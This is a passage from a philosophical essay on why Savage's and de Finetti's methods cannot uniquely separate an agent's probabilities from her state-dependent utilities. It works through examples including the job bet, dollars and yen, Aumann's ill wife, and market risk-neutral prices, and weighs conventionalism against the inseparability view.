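She bets on losing her job even though she expects to keep it. An observer who follows Savage's method would conclude that she thinks B is more likely than A, and could work out by how much. With probabilities of 3/7 for A and 4/7 for B, and the sums worth 1 and 2 in both states, the two bets have expected utilities of 10/7 and 11/7, which are the original expected utilities divided by 1.4. The expected utility of every other act that pays one of the two sums in each state is also divided by 1.4, so the observer could not discover the mistake from her choices among these acts.

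### The reweighting argument

The example is one case of a general argument. Suppose a probability function P and a utility function *u* reproduce an agent's ranking, and *u* gives each prize the same value in every state. An act *f*, which yields the prize *f*(s) in state s, has the expected utility

sum over all states s of P(s) × *u*(*f*(s))

Now choose any other probability function Q that gives a positive probability to the same states as P. For each prize *x* and each of those states, let

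*v*(*x*, s) = P(s) × *u*(*x*) / Q(s)

When we calculate expected utilities with Q and *v*, we multiply *v*(*x*, s) by Q(s), which gives P(s) × *u*(*x*) again. Every term in the sum is unchanged, so every act has the same expected utility as before, and P with *u* is equivalent to Q with *v*. If we halve the probability of a state and double the utility of every prize in it, the agent's choices stay the same, because they depend only on the product of probability and utility.

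If an agent seems to think that a die is fair, we can instead describe her as almost certain that it will land on six, as long as we also say that she cares very little about what she wins when it does.

The same argument applies to Ramsey's method. His test for probability 1/2 was whether the agent is always indifferent to swapping the prize she gets if a proposition is true with the one she gets if it is false. Some of his followers count any proposition that passes this test as ethically neutral. Baccelli shows that such a proposition could just as well have probability 1/3, if every prize is worth 3/2 of its original utility when the proposition is true and 3/4 when it is false. The agent is still indifferent, since 1/3 × 3/2 and 2/3 × 3/4 are both 1/2. He concludes that a theorist who assumes an ethically neutral proposition has assumed the problem away.

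Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, gives a version of the argument that covers infinitely many states. He multiplies the probabilities by any bounded, positive function of the state, divides the utilities by the same function, and rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. He adds that even if degrees of belief are a real psychological phenomenon, a probability function describes them correctly, and the agent satisfies all of Savage's axioms, we can't tell from her choices whether the probabilities that Savage's theorem assigns her are the ones she has.

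Savage's theorem therefore gives a unique probability function only if the utility function is taken to be state-independent. Karni calls the choice of such a utility function a convention. The theorem is correct, but the usual statement of it leaves out the state-independence condition.

### What the third and fourth postulates exclude

Two of Savage's axioms concern how prizes compare in different states, but they rule out only some kinds of state-dependent utility.

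Savage's third postulate requires that if an agent prefers one prize to another, she also prefers it given any event that matters to her choices. To test this, we compare two acts that yield the same prizes unless the event happens, in which case one yields the first prize and the other yields the second. The postulate excludes prizes that change rank between states. Someone who prefers an umbrella to sunglasses if it rains, but sunglasses to an umbrella if it doesn't, violates it.

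Savage's fourth postulate requires that an agent's preference about which event to bet on doesn't depend on the prizes. If she would rather bet on rain than on a strike when she can win £10, she must also prefer to bet on rain when she can win £1,000. Otherwise we couldn't consistently infer from her bets which event she thinks is more likely.

An agent can break the fourth postulate without breaking the third. Suppose there are two equally likely states. In one, she gets home as usual, and £0, £20 and £100 are worth 0, 1 and 10 to her. In the other, she is stranded at a station at night, and they are worth 0, 5 and 6, because £20 pays for a taxi. She prefers more money to less in both states, as the third postulate requires. But she would rather bet on being stranded if the prize is £20 (an expected utility of 2.5 against 0.5) and on getting home if it is £100 (5 against 3).

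*State Dependent Expected Utility for Savage's State Space* (1999) covers agents like this one. It drops Savage's fourth postulate but keeps the condition that more is better in every state, which seems natural for economic applications.

But both postulates allow the worth of prizes to be stretched or shifted by a different amount in each state. Suppose a prize *x* is worth *m*(s) × *u*(*x*) + *k*(s) in state s, where *m*(s) is positive. The number *m*(s) stretches or shrinks the differences between prizes in that state, while *k*(s) makes all of them better or worse by the same amount. The order of the prizes is the same in every state, so the third postulate holds. For the fourth, compare a bet on A with a bet on B, when each pays *x* if she wins and *y* if she loses. The first bet's expected utility exceeds the second's by

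[P(A) × *m*(A) − P(B) × *m*(B)] × [*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*)]

Here A and B are single states, and in any other state the two bets pay the same. Since *x* is the better prize, the second bracket is positive, so her preference between the bets depends only on the first bracket. That bracket doesn't contain the prizes, so the fourth postulate holds too.

The formula also shows that Savage's method gives each state a probability proportional to P(s) × *m*(s), the agent's own probability multiplied by how much her prizes matter in that state. In the job example, *m* is 1 for A and 2 for B, so the products are 0.6 and 0.8, which the method rescales to probabilities of 3/7 and 4/7.

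The shift *k*(s) doesn't affect the ranking of acts. The job example counted only what the money adds to her life and left out how bad it is to lose a job. If we subtract 10 from everything in state B, the two sums are worth −8 and −6 there. Every act's expected utility falls by 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the ranking stays the same. Under Savage's theory, we therefore can't tell from her choices whether she dreads losing her job, longs for it, or doesn't care.

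A stronger axiom wouldn't settle the probabilities. Baccelli points out that equivalent pairs reproduce the same ranking, so the ranking satisfies Savage's axioms whichever pair we use to describe it. Any further condition on the ranking would also hold or fail regardless of the pair.

### Dollars and yen

In *State-Dependent Utilities*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1990) give a case in which two different probability functions are each paired with a natural, state-independent utility function. They use it to answer a critic who might suspect that the alternative pairs are mathematical curiosities, because most of them assign odd values to prizes in each state.

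There are three possible states, in which a dollar is worth 100, 125 and 150 yen respectively. The agent can exchange money at the actual rate without a fee, and her utility for money is proportional to the amount.

We first offer her three tickets, each of which pays $1 in a different state and nothing in the others. She is indifferent between them. If a dollar is worth the same to her in every state, she must think the states are equally likely, so each has probability 1/3.

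We then offer her three tickets that pay ¥100 instead, and she is no longer indifferent between them. The winning ticket's ¥100 is worth $1 in the state where a dollar costs ¥100, and 80 cents and about 67 cents in the other two. With a probability of 1/3 for each state, the tickets have expected values of 33.3, 26.7 and 22.2 cents. They total 82.2 cents, which is what she would give to receive ¥100 in every state. If we treat yen as having constant worth, each ticket's share of this total is the probability of its state.

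| Exchange rate | Probability from dollar bets | Worth of ¥100 | Probability from yen bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 = ¥100 | 0.3333 | $1.00 | 0.4054 |
| $1 = ¥125 | 0.3333 | $0.80 | 0.3243 |
| $1 = ¥150 | 0.3333 | $0.67 | 0.2703 |

The yen probabilities can also explain the dollar bets. A dollar is worth ¥100, ¥125 or ¥150, depending on the state. The expected values of the three dollar tickets are therefore 0.4054 × 100, 0.3243 × 125 and 0.2703 × 150, which all come to about 40.5 yen. So someone who thought the first state was the most likely, and valued yen equally in every state, would be indifferent between the dollar tickets, as this agent is.

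Suppose one observer in New York offers an agent dollar bets and another in Tokyo offers her yen bets. Both would find that she satisfies all of Savage's axioms. The New York observer would report that her unique probability for each state is 1/3, while the Tokyo observer would report a different probability for each of the three states. Both would have applied the theorem correctly, and her choices would be consistent.

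Dollars and yen can't both have constant worth, since the states are defined by the exchange rate between them. If we put both currencies on one list of prizes, the agent violates the third postulate, because she prefers ¥110 to $1 when the rate is ¥100 to the dollar, and $1 to ¥110 when it is ¥125. This shows that the worth of at least one currency varies, but not which one. Even if she shops in dollars, the dollar's worth may vary, because it may buy less at home in the same states in which it buys fewer yen. We would then have to look for another prize with constant worth, such as a week's groceries, but the same doubt would arise about that, so adding prizes to the list doesn't tell us which one to choose.

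### The small-worlds anomaly

Savage had met a version of this problem. He knew that nobody makes decisions by considering every way the whole world might turn out. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) he called the complete description of the world the grand world and a simplified description a small world. Each state of a small world covers many states of the grand world, and a small world's prizes leave out a lot of detail.

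Savage gives the example of a man called Jones who can buy a sedan, buy a convertible, or go without a car and keep his thousand dollars. How much Jones enjoys a convertible will depend on many things he doesn't yet know, such as the weather and how well the car runs. So a definite prize in the small world, such as owning a convertible, is an act in the grand world, because its outcome depends on the state.

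Savage found that a small world could satisfy all his axioms and still give an event a different probability from the one it had in the grand world. He called such a small world a pseudo-microcosm. He thought there was little danger of being misled by one, but admitted he couldn't find a practical test for recognizing one.

For example, suppose Jones may win a small car or a large one in a prize draw, and he thinks petrol is as likely to become expensive as to stay cheap. Averaging over everything else he is unsure about, the cars are worth 4 and 8 to him if petrol stays cheap, and 2 and 4 if it becomes expensive. Having no car is worth 0 to him either way. Both cars lose half their worth when petrol is expensive, so his bets for cars obey the third and fourth postulates. But the probability of cheap petrol inferred from those bets is (1/2 × 4) / (1/2 × 4 + 1/2 × 2) = 2/3, not the 1/2 he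 gives it in the grand world.

Savage attributed the anomaly to the way the small world was constructed. Schervish and his colleagues argue that it is another case of the dollar and yen problem, in which two equivalent descriptions of the same preferences treat different things as constant. The small world holds the worth of owning a car constant, while the grand world holds constant the worth of Jones's final, fully detailed experiences.

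If they are right, a more detailed description doesn't remove the difficulty by itself. Savage could call the small world's probability wrong only because he assumed the grand world's was correct. But we also infer the grand world's probabilities from bets, and they are correct only if its prizes are worth the same in every state. The axioms can't guarantee this for either world.

### Aumann's letter and Savage's reply

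In the exchange-rate case, an agent could reasonably say that she has no firm view about which currency is stable. The game theorist Robert Aumann described a case in which the worth of the prize obviously varies. The economist Jacques Drèze published Aumann's *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987) as an appendix to his own paper, and also published Savage's reply.

Aumann imagined a man who loves his wife so much that life would mean very little to him without her. She is gravely ill and needs a dangerous operation. He can choose between a bet that pays $100 if she survives and one that pays $100 if a coin lands heads. Even if he thinks she has a 50% chance of surviving, he will prefer to bet on her survival, because the money would be of little use to him if she died. Savage's method would imply that he thinks her survival is more likely than heads.

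We can use numbers to see how large the error might be. Suppose the $100 is worth 1 to him if she lives and 0.1 if she dies, and he thinks she has an even chance of living. The bet on her survival is worth 0.5, and the bet on the coin is worth 0.5 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.275. Savage's method would give her survival a probability of 0.5/0.55, or about 0.91. Even if he thought she had only one chance in ten, he would still prefer the bet on her survival, which would be worth 0.1, to the bet on the coin, which would be worth 0.095.

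The error comes from the stretch, *m*(s), because he would stop caring about money if she died. The shift alone would cause no error. If her death made his life much worse but left an extra $100 worth as much to him as before, his bets would reveal his probabilities correctly.

If the husband would be indifferent to every prize after his wife's death, Savage's theorem would imply that he is certain she will survive, even if he were in despair about her chances. This is because Savage calls an event null if the agent is indifferent between any two acts that differ only in what they yield when it happens, and the theorem gives every null event a probability of zero. The reweighting argument therefore understates the problem by holding the null states fixed. A state may be null because the agent thinks it is impossible or because nothing she could win in it would matter to her, and her choices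 are the same in both cases.

Savage agreed that the difficulties were serious, and said he was prepared to live with them until something better came along. But he also defended his framework, in which a prize is supposed to describe everything that matters to the person. The husband's prize is then something like "$100 and my wife alive" rather than just $100, and it could be worth the same to him in every state. The theory then requires him to consider receiving that prize even in the state in which the operation kills her. Savage was willing to accept this, and to imagine that she dies in the medical sense but is restored to her husband in good health. He knew this would sound grotesque, and compared it to saying that he wouldn't mind being hanged as long as it did no harm to his health or reputation.

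### Prizes that cannot occur in every state

Savage had given similar advice in his book. Gaifman and Liu discuss his example of a woman going on a picnic who can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racquet. She would rather have the bathing suit if the picnic is near water, and the racquet if it is near a tennis court. If we treat owning the bathing suit and owning the racquet as prizes, her preferences break the third postulate. Savage recommends describing the prizes more fully, for example as "a refreshing swim with friends" or as sitting on a beach with a new racquet while her friends swim.

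This makes it much more plausible that each prize is worth the same to her in every state. If a prize already includes everything she cares about, its worth can't depend on the state. A defender of Savage could therefore argue that the state-independent pair is the correct one, but we can't establish this from her ranking of acts. We would also have to judge that the prizes were completely described, and the dollar and yen example shows that a list of prizes can satisfy the axioms without being complete.

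The larger problem is that the theorem also needs constant acts, which yield the same prize in every state. Gaifman and Liu point out that a constant act for the swim would require the woman to enjoy a refreshing swim with her friends while sitting on a beach with a racquet, watching them swim.

Gaifman and Liu (2018), in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, find the same difficulty in the example Savage used to introduce his theory. A man is finishing an omelet that his wife began. She has broken five good eggs into a bowl, and he has to decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. One possible prize is a good six-egg omelet, and the constant act for this prize would have to produce it even if the sixth egg was rotten. They add the case of a traveller who finds at the airport that her flight has been cancelled. The theory requires her to consider arriving by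 plane at the scheduled time, or something equally good, even in the state where the flight is cancelled. They also report the mathematician Peter Fishburn's remark that two states might have no possible prizes in common.

This puts Savage's advice in tension with his method. If we describe prizes briefly, as sums of money or pieces of sports equipment, they can occur in every state, but their worth may vary from state to state. As we add detail to keep their worth constant, they can occur in fewer states. If the description of a prize covers everything that matters, including which state has come about, the prize can occur in only one state, and no real bet could offer the same prize on two different events. To discover the agent's probabilities, we would have to rely on her preferences among acts that nobody could perform.

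We could try to avoid impossible prizes by replacing each one with an equally good sum of money, but there are three objections to this. Gaifman and Liu object that it isn't clear what it means for a sum to be as good as a six-egg omelet to someone who still has to finish making the omelet. They add that we would lose the main attraction of Savage's theory, which is that it can evaluate outcomes other than money. The third objection, from Aumann's case, is that the worth of money itself varies between states.

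Gaifman and Liu's own solution is a version of the theorem that needs only two constant acts instead of one for every prize. It covers decisions between finitely many options with finitely many possible prizes, which they think is all a theory of human decisions has to handle. The woman would no longer have to imagine swimming on dry land, as long as there were two other prizes she could receive anywhere.

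Their theorem removes most of the impossible acts but still leaves the agent's probabilities open. It requires her to prefer one of the two constant prizes to the other in every state, but not necessarily by the same amount. If the prizes were $100 and nothing, Aumann's husband could satisfy this requirement, and his bets for those prizes would still exaggerate his confidence that his wife will live.

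### How the gap compares with Jeffrey's

Savage's theory and Jeffrey's both allow several pairs of probability and utility functions to fit one preference ranking, but Savage's constrains the probabilities far less. With Savage's acts, we can choose a new probability for every state that isn't null, as long as they are all positive and sum to 1. For a six-sided die, we can choose five of the probabilities independently. In Jeffrey's theory, we can choose only one number, *c*, which determines the new probability of every proposition.

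The difference comes from what the agent ranks. Each of Savage's acts yields some prize in every state, so choosing between acts never means choosing between states. Jeffrey's agent also ranks the states themselves, by how good it would be to learn that each is true. For example, she compares learning that she will keep her job with learning that she will lose it, and each of these with learning that she will keep it and win some money.

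The job example shows how much this adds. On one description, she gives A and B probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the two sums are worth 1 and 2 if she keeps her job and −8 and −6 if she loses it. On the other, A and B have probabilities of 3/7 and 4/7, and the sums are worth 1 and 2 in both states. Both descriptions give the same ranking of Savage's acts, but they give different rankings of news. On the first, she would rather learn that she will keep her job and win the smaller sum than that she will lose it and win the larger one; on the second, she has the opposite preference. Jeffrey's agent ranks these two propositions, so her ranking rules out at least one of the descriptions.

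The two theories differ most when the agent doesn't care which state occurs. Suppose she would be equally pleased to learn that the die had landed on any of its six faces. She then ranks each face level with the tautology, and in Jeffrey's theory her ranking determines an exact probability for each face. Savage's theory doesn't use her ranking of the faces, so her ranking of acts is compatible with any six positive probabilities that sum to 1.

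Larger stakes narrow the range of *c* in Jeffrey's theory, but adding better or worse prizes in Savage's doesn't affect the reweighting argument, because we can divide a large utility by Q(s) as easily as a small one. We need a different kind of information to separate the beliefs of Savage's agent from her desires. For example, Schervish and his colleagues prove that her preferences among hypothetical lotteries with stated odds for both the prize and the state would be enough.

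Anyone who wants to infer beliefs from behaviour alone will have trouble getting Jeffrey's extra information. We can offer someone a choice between two bets on the weather, but not between rain and sunshine. To find out which she would rather learn, we usually have to ask her or rely on her reflection. Baccelli sets Jeffrey and Joyce aside for this reason, as part of an introspective tradition that doesn't address what choices reveal. But Savage's theory has only a limited advantage here, since we also can't offer his agent many of the acts she has to rank, such as making a six-egg omelet with a rotten egg.

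## The view that only the combination is real

If two pairs of beliefs and desires lead an agent to all the same preferences, perhaps neither pair is more correct than the other. We attribute beliefs and desires to people largely to explain what they prefer and do. If two attributions explain every preference equally well, the difference between them explains nothing and may not correspond to any fact.

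This thought supports two views of different strength. Conventionalism, a view about measurement, holds that treating some prizes as constant is the theorist's choice, and that the resulting probabilities needn't be anyone's beliefs. A conventionalist can still think that people have definite beliefs, which we would have to discover in some other way. The stronger inseparability view holds that an agent has a single valuation of what might happen, and that no fact determines how to divide it into probability and utility.

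### Constant prizes as a convention

Karni, who calls Savage's assumption of constant prizes a convention, accepts only the weaker view. He thinks beliefs are real mental phenomena that probabilities can measure. Since we can't tell from an agent's choices whether Savage's probabilities are the agent's beliefs, he concludes that the theorem gives no behavioural foundation for Bayesian statistics, which starts from a person's degrees of belief and revises them as data come in.

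Choosing which prize to treat as constant is like choosing what to measure speed against. Someone walking through a moving train has one speed relative to the train and another relative to the ground, and neither is her real speed. Similarly, the first exchange-rate state had a probability of 1/3 when we treated dollars as constant and about 0.41 when we treated yen as constant. A conventionalist can say that each probability is correct relative to its currency, and that the agent's choices don't determine a probability independent of both. The choice of prize is less like the choice of a zero for a temperature scale, because a new zero never changes which of two days was hotter, whereas treating a different prize as constant can change which of two events comes out as likelier.

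We can always pick something to measure speed against, but some agents have no prizes suitable for measuring their beliefs. The woman who needed a taxi when she was stranded preferred to bet on one event when the prize was £20 and on the other when it was £100, so no state-independent utility function fits her bets. In *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, Baccelli (2017) points out that she isn't irrational. She breaks Savage's fourth postulate, but Baccelli thinks that postulate is a requirement on a technique for measuring beliefs, not on the beliefs themselves. This is a problem for anyone who defines a person's beliefs as whatever the convention yields, since she would then have none.

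### Rubin's weights

In 1987 the statistician Herman Rubin published a set of axioms for rational behaviour that don't separate utility from probability. *Rationality in Rubin's Sense* (Wechsler 1991) reports that Rubin was looking for a consistent alternative to Bayesian theory and made his axioms as weak as he could. An agent who follows them still maximizes a kind of utility.

Rubin starts from choices instead of a preference ranking. For each set of actions, we record which ones the agent would choose. The agent may choose at random, for example by spinning a roulette wheel. The axioms are roughly as follows.

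1. She chooses something from any set of one, two or three actions.
2. If we remove some of the actions she didn't choose, her choice stays the same.
3. If chance decides which of several problems she will face, she makes her choice for each one independently of the others. Rubin called this the "nature isn't against you" axiom.
4. A technical axiom extends her choices to infinite sets of actions.
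5. Another technical axiom requires her choices to be continuous.
6. If she would make the same choice whichever state she knew to be the actual one, she also makes it when she doesn't know the state. This corresponds to what Savage called the sure-thing principle.

The first five axioms give her a utility function for choices in a known state, unique up to its zero and unit. There is one such function for each state. With the sixth, her choices under uncertainty maximize a weighted sum of these functions:

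U = *w*₁U₁ + *w*₂U₂ + …

The weight on each state depends on the unit of that state's utility function, which is arbitrary, so the weights need not be probabilities even though they look like them. If a state has probability *p* and we multiply its utilities by *a* to put them on a common scale, its weight is *p* × *a*. Suppose an agent gives two states probabilities of 1/4 and 3/4, and the gap between her best and worst options is worth 6 in the first state and 2 in the second. If we rescale the utilities in each state to run from 0 to 1, both weights are 1.5. An agent with the same rescaled utilities who thought the states equally likely, and for whom the gap was the same in both, would make the same choices.

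Some theorists object that the roulette wheel introduces probabilities at the start, but this makes the result more striking, because even agreed odds don't give the agent separate probabilities for the states. The wheel can measure how much she prefers one action to another within a state, but it can't put utilities in different states on a common scale. Rubin compared this to the difficulty of comparing different people's utilities.

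Rubin thought that an agent who followed his axioms had a true overall utility, even though she might need an infinitely fast computer to work it out, so he was a realist about the combination. He also allowed that anyone who wanted separate probabilities and utilities could add axioms to get them. His theorem shows that an agent can meet a demanding standard of rationality without having separate probabilities, but it does not show that she lacks them.

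### What de Finetti's bets measure

In 1937, the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti offered a simpler way to derive probabilities from behaviour. He took your probability for an event to be the price at which you would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. He held that the concept of probability has no further meaning.

He showed that your prices obey the laws of probability if and only if nobody can use them to make you lose money for certain. For example, if you would pay 60 cents for a ticket on rain and 50 cents for a ticket on no rain, someone can sell you both for $1.10, and you will get back exactly $1. Economists call such a guaranteed profit arbitrage. Nau and McCardle (1991), in *Arbitrage, Rationality, and Equilibrium*, extend the result to agents who buy at one price and sell only at a higher one. Such an agent avoids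 sure losses if and only if some probability distribution gives every bet she accepts an expected payoff of at least zero. The argument works only if the bets are so small that accepting one doesn't affect her attitude to the next.

These prices obey the laws of probability, but that doesn't make them beliefs. Suppose a farmer thinks there is a 20% chance of drought, and an extra dollar would be worth three times as much to her in a drought because she would be poor. Per dollar, the drought ticket's payoff counts for 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, against 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for a ticket that pays if there is no drought. Her price for the drought ticket is therefore 0.6/(0.6 + 0.8), or about 43 cents. As with Savage's method, her price for a state combines her probability P(s) with the worth of an extra dollar to her there, *m*(s):

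π(s) = P(s) × *m*(s) / (sum of the same product over all states)

Economists call π a risk-neutral probability because it is the probability that would explain her prices if an extra dollar were worth the same to her in every state.

Even if the farmer's utility isn't state-dependent, so that a given total wealth is worth the same to her in a wet year and a dry one, her prices would still be misleading because she expects to have less in a dry year. An observer could correct for this by learning how much she would own in each state and how quickly extra money loses value to her, but Nau and McCardle consider that generally impractical, if not impossible. The correction would also assume that the same total wealth is worth the same to her in every state, which is the constant-prize convention again.

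### Two states and a market price

This calculation is routine in financial markets. In an example that Nau and McCardle adapt from the literature on corporate investment, a security costs $20 today and will be worth $36 next year if the economy is good or $12 if it is bad. People can borrow or lend at 8% interest.

We can use these prices to value a claim that pays $1 next year in the good state and nothing in the bad one. We buy 1/24 of a share, which will be worth $1.50 in the good state or $0.50 in the bad one, and borrow enough to owe $0.50 next year. Repaying the loan leaves $1 or nothing, as required. The cost today is $20/24 − $0.50/1.08, or about 37 cents. By the same method, a claim that pays $1 only in the bad state costs about 56 cents. Adding a year's interest to the two prices gives 0.4 and 0.6, which are the risk-neutral probabilities.

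Traders may disagree about the chance of a good year. Suppose each has a risk tolerance of $200, meaning that every additional $200 of wealth divides the value of an extra dollar to her by about 2.7. If they can trade freely, each buys or sells until market prices match the value of an extra dollar to her in each state. They end up with the following positions.

| Trader's probability of a good year | Worth of an extra dollar in a good year, compared with a bad year | Where her wealth ends up |
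|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 | $139 more in a bad year |
| 0.4 | 1 | The same in both |
| 0.5 | 2/3 | $81 more in a good year |
| 0.8 | 1/6 | $358 more in a good year |

All four now accept 0.4 as the price for the good state. If we knew that they all had a risk tolerance of $200, we could work out their beliefs from their holdings. Without knowing their risk tolerance, we can't, even if we know both prices and holdings. A trader who gave the good year a probability of 0.8 and had a risk tolerance of only about $45 would end up with $81 more in a good year, the same as the trader in the third row.

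Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler, who showed how widely such distortions affect attempts to measure people's probabilities, called this agreement among traders "startling and unreasonable". Nau and McCardle reply that it is harmless, because decisions don't require separating beliefs from desires. Suppose a company can buy a licence to postpone a decision about a new plant. If it waits, it will build only in a good year, for a profit of $67.68. Buying 2.82 shares and borrowing $31.33 would produce the same payoffs at a net cost of $25.07, so the company should pay no more than that for the licence. This limit is the same whether its manager thinks a good year has a probability of 0.5 or 0.8. If she used a probability of 0.5 and discounted the expected profit at 20%, the shares' average return at that probability, she would value the licence at $28.20 and might overpay.

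The licence is an easy case because the market already sells its payoffs in another form. Nau and McCardle accept that most uncertainties have no such market. *Coherent decision analysis with inseparable probabilities and utilities* (Nau 1995) makes the more general claim that the distorted bets still contain enough information to find the decision that maximizes the agent's utility. The reweighting argument would lead us to expect this, since expected utility depends only on the products of probabilities and utilities.

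But a quantity can be unnecessary for decisions and still exist. Nau and McCardle compare the agent's true probabilities and utilities to entropy, which physicists can't measure directly. Physicists do observe temperature, which depends on how entropy changes with energy. The comparison supports Nau and McCardle's claim that indirect measurement is respectable, but it gives little support to the inseparability view, because physicists don't conclude that a system's entropy is indeterminate.

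Nau's later position is less cautious. The introduction to his *Arbitrage and Rational Decisions* (2025) has a section called "The impossibility of measuring beliefs". He has also argued that probability, understood as a measure of pure belief free of attitudes to money, doesn't exist, and that only the betting rates do. To conclude that something doesn't exist because it can't be measured, we need a premise about what it takes to exist. De Finetti had such a premise, since Dawid's *Probability, Causality and the Empirical World* describes him as an extreme positivist who gave meaning only to observable events and quantities. Anyone who thinks there can be facts about a mind that no bet would reveal can accept all of Nau's mathematics and reject his conclusion.

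### Expected values without a utility function

Nesov and Demski reach the inseparability view from Jeffrey's theory, without appealing to money or markets. Nesov treats an agent's probability and utility functions as data that together determine her preferences, and he considers neither more objective than the other. On his view, her preferences still rule out many probability functions, so she can't believe whatever she likes. Nor is an outsider free to replace the probability functions that remain with something they consider more objective.

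Demski's version has no basic utility function. Jeffrey's agent doesn't have to evaluate invented gambles, so she doesn't need a utility for each outcome. She can assign expected values directly to events such as a swim or a day's rain, provided these values satisfy the averaging rule. Demski finds this more realistic, because people can compare two events much more easily than two complete descriptions of the world.

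We can often construct a utility function afterwards. When propositions are sets of points on a line, as in the enlarged weather example, we can assign values to the points so that their averages are the agent's expected values. But these values depend on which of the equivalent pairs we start from. Demski argues that the agent can have coherent expected values without such a function.

One objection is that this is only relabelling. Even if we can rewrite the quotient that gives desirability with a new numerator and denominator, calling the new denominator a "probability" doesn't make it a belief. We expect beliefs to change with evidence, for example, whereas the new function might be just a by-product of the algebra.

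However, the new function also changes correctly with evidence. Suppose someone gives a good year a probability of 0.5, and an extra dollar is worth 2/3 as much to her in a good year as in a bad one, so her risk-neutral probability of a good year is 0.4. She then reads a forecast that was twice as likely to appear before a good year as before a bad one. By Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, her probability rises to 2/3. If the worth of money to her in each state stays the same, her new risk-neutral probability is (2/3 × 2/3) / (2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1), or 4/7. Applying Bayes' rule directly to the old risk-neutral probability also gives 4/7, since (0.4 × 2) / (0.4 × 2 + 0.6) = 4/7. The equivalent pairs in Jeffrey's theory also continue to agree after the agent learns that a proposition is true. We therefore can't tell which function is the belief by checking whether it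 obeys the laws of probability and changes correctly with evidence. The objection is right that the label proves nothing about the new function, but the same is true of the original function.

A harder case for Demski is the traveller choosing between two paths. On the first pair, her choice was no evidence about which world she was in, and on the second it was. It seems absurd that the second pair could be as good as the first when she sees no connection between her choice and the world. Demski agrees that the correlation is strange, but regards it as a surprising consequence of Jeffrey's axioms and thinks that theories like Savage's rule it out by cheating. That reply is fair if we have only the traveller's preferences to go on. But if she also has a view about what depends on what, which isn't itself a preference, we have a reason to choose the first pair.

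The physicist E. T. Jaynes offers a different way to resist this view. He derived the rules of probability from requirements on consistent reasoning, such as reaching the same conclusion by every valid route, before introducing any preferences. *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said “PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST”* (Costa, 2026) contrasts de Finetti with Jaynes, for whom probability was a form of epistemic objectivity. On Jaynes's view, two people with the same information should assign the same probabilities, even if they want different things.

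The reply is that consistent reasoning can start from either of two equivalent probability functions, since both obey the same rules. Jaynes's further claim about shared information concerns what people ought to believe, which isn't always what they do believe. Jaynes's approach would help us design a reasoner from scratch, because we could set its probabilities before giving it any desires. Nesov accepts that probability has a more independent role when we start with a world and only a vague idea of how to act in it, but his claim is about interpreting an agent who already has preferences.

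### Hoping and expecting

The most natural objection to inseparability is that people can tell hoping for something from expecting it. Baccelli imagines asking a local expert who will win an election in a remote country. She expects one candidate to win, but thinks his victory would be so disastrous that she wouldn't care about any money she received afterwards. As with the husband who would be indifferent to every prize after his wife's death, her bets suggest she is certain that the candidate will lose.

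This is no problem for conventionalists, who already accept that a person's bets may not match her beliefs. But defenders of the inseparability view have to explain what the expert means when she says that she expects a result she dreads.

A defender of this view can deny that the expert is reporting the strength of a feeling. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* argues that if degrees of belief were intensities of a feeling, it would be a mystery why the feeling should respond to evidence or guide choices in line with expected utility. The paper finds it more promising to define strength of belief at least partly by how the agent is disposed to choose. The defender can add that every equivalent pair contains a probability function that changes with evidence and a utility function that does not, so the expert can distinguish expectation from hope even if no fact settles the exact numbers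 for either.

I think the second point explains why the distinction seems so obvious, but it doesn't explain her forecast.

She says that he is more likely to win than to lose, but some of the pairs that fit her bets don't give winning the higher probability. Her client asked because he wanted to know what she thought would happen, not to predict how she would bet, and her answer told him something her bets didn't. A defender of inseparability can treat her answer as one more piece of behaviour, but must then explain why it should count for less than a bet in determining what she believes.

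### What happens to the goal

Neither view makes an agent's goals arbitrary. Her preference ranking determines exactly which pairs are equivalent, so the class of equivalent pairs is a definite fact about her. The inseparability view implies that she has no definite goal apart from her beliefs, while conventionalism implies only that her choices can't identify one.

In Savage's theory, the class of equivalent pairs settles much of what she wants within each state. If Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's when she passes her exam, this holds for every equivalent pair, because reweighting multiplies all the utilities in a state by the same number. But there is no definite answer to how much more Cardiff matters after a pass than after a fail. Only the combination of how much it matters and how likely each result is has a fixed value, apart from the choice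 of unit. The comparison becomes definite once we specify her probabilities.

In Jeffrey's theory, even the relative sizes of Eve's preferences can vary. When she was waiting to hear about her paper, a revision was halfway from rejection to acceptance on one pair and three quarters of the way on another. The order of her preferences stays the same, and so does a more complicated comparison of four propositions. For example, acceptance, revision, "rejected or revised", and rejection have desirabilities of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 0 on the first pair, and 1, 3/4, 1/2 and 0 on the second.

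- Acceptance beats "rejected or revised" by 3 times as much as revision does on the first pair, and by 2 times as much on the second.
- Acceptance beats rejection by 2 times as much as revision does on the first pair, and by 4/3 times as much on the second.

Dividing the first ratio by the second gives 3/2 on both pairs. Mathematicians call this quotient a cross-ratio, and no fractional linear transformation changes it. Eve's preferences therefore contain definite information about the strength of her desires, but not enough to determine how much more she wants one outcome than another.

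Eve's goal can also stay the same as she learns. If she hears that the journal hasn't accepted her paper, the first pair gives rejection and revision equal probabilities, and the second gives them 1/3 and 2/3. Each pair keeps its original utilities for the three outcomes, so both fit the common idea of an agent whose beliefs change while her goal doesn't. But the goal she keeps is different on each pair.

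## The view that richer choices separate belief from desire

The ordinalists denied that desires had measurable strengths because they considered only choices among sure outcomes, not lotteries. Several economists and statisticians think the inseparability view rests on the same kind of mistake. On their view, two pairs of beliefs and desires seem to fit an agent's preferences equally well only because the agent has ranked too few kinds of option, and ranking more kinds would show that one pair is wrong.

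Lotteries also give us a standard for judging these proposals. We could offer the traveller a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and we only had to assume that she would weigh it by its expected utility. A method for separating beliefs from desires should likewise use options we could actually offer someone, and its assumptions should be easier to defend than the assumption it replaces, that each prize is worth the same in every state.

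### Supposed probabilities

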